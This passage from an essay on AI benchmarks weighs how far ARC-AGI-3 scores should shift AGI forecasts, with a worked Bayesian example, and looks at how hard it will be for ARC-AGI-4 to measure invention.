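A common criticism is that ARC's problems are too tidy. ARC Prize now says much the same about ARC-AGI-3, whose games have a tightly bounded format, fixed rules and a definite goal. A game doesn't change while the player thinks, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize drew the first level of ls20 as a graph of its possible states and calculated the exact chance that random play would win. Nobody could draw such a graph for running a shop or a hospital ward, where other people act while the manager is thinking and may disagree about the goal.

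This limits Knoop's most important prediction. In March he said that ARC-AGI-3 would probably signal when agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they had never seen. The signal came in September, but ARC Prize said in the same announcement that the games didn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A high score shows that a model can find hidden rules and goals when they exist, but the games can't show whether that ability carries over to situations without fixed rules.

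A defender can reply that a signpost doesn't need to resemble what it predicts. ARC Prize called the first two tests a "canary" for AI reasoning, and canaries were useful in mines because miners knew that the same gas harmed birds and people. A shared cause is less certain for ARC, since practice on similar puzzles can raise a score without improving anything else.

A reader who commented on The Algorithmic Bridge's article took the stricter view that ARC can show that a model lacks human-level intelligence but can never show that a model has reached it, so even a score of 100% would be irrelevant. The July case also weakens the claim that ARC can show a lack of human-level intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed to show that it was very far from human performance, but with its memory switched on, the model was ten points behind the average tester on the public games.

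### How far should a score move a forecast?

People who followed ARC closely changed their expectations about the test much more than about AGI. After the 7.8% score, The Algorithmic Bridge extended the trend and guessed that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year, but still considered AGI quite far off. The guess was right for models with their memory on and somewhat early for the Standard harness. Manifold's traders had put the chance of a 50% score within the year at about even, so the September result was only mildly surprising to them.

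Under Bayes' rule, a dramatic result may justify only a small update if forecasters already expected strong models. Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, that general AI will arrive by some date. If a jump like September's is three times as likely when general AI is that close as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 2, or 60%. But if the forecaster had already accounted for the summer's mathematical proofs, which came from closely related models, the jump might be only 1.2 times as likely. The odds would then become 1.2 to 2, or about 38%.

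So the same score justified a big update for someone who had been watching only ARC, but a small one for someone who had also been watching mathematics and coding.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the move to invention

Work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, and Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release it in the first quarter of 2027. ARC-AGI-4 targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was also exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

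ARC Prize had long regarded invention as the largest remaining gap in AI's abilities. In its review of 2025, it said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. A year later, after models had settled several famous open problems, it said that frontier AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them precisely enough to check a solution. The remaining gap is the earlier stage, in which someone invents the concept or asks the question.

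The cycle double cover proof illustrates this distinction. Mathematicians noticed the pattern in the 1970s, defined it and guessed that it held in general. Half a century later, GPT-5.6 Sol proved it using their methods. A test of invention would presumably have to measure something closer to coming up with the conjecture than to proving it.

Such a test will be hard to score. A program can mark a grid puzzle, which has one correct answer, or a game, which has a winning state, but a new idea has no answer key. If ARC Prize sets tasks whose solutions a program can check, companies can train on similar tasks, as they probably did with grid puzzles. If it relies on human judges, the scores will depend on their taste and be harder to compare from year to year.

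The foundation may also find it hard to keep every task solvable by ordinary people. They could work out a colour puzzle or a short game, but few of them have original ideas on demand in a 90-minute session. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If ARC-AGI-4 needs exceptional people as its human baseline, that criterion will be closer to being met than a launch score near zero would suggest. If ordinary people solve the tasks easily and models can't, the foundation will have found a gap that was not apparent from a year of famous proofs.
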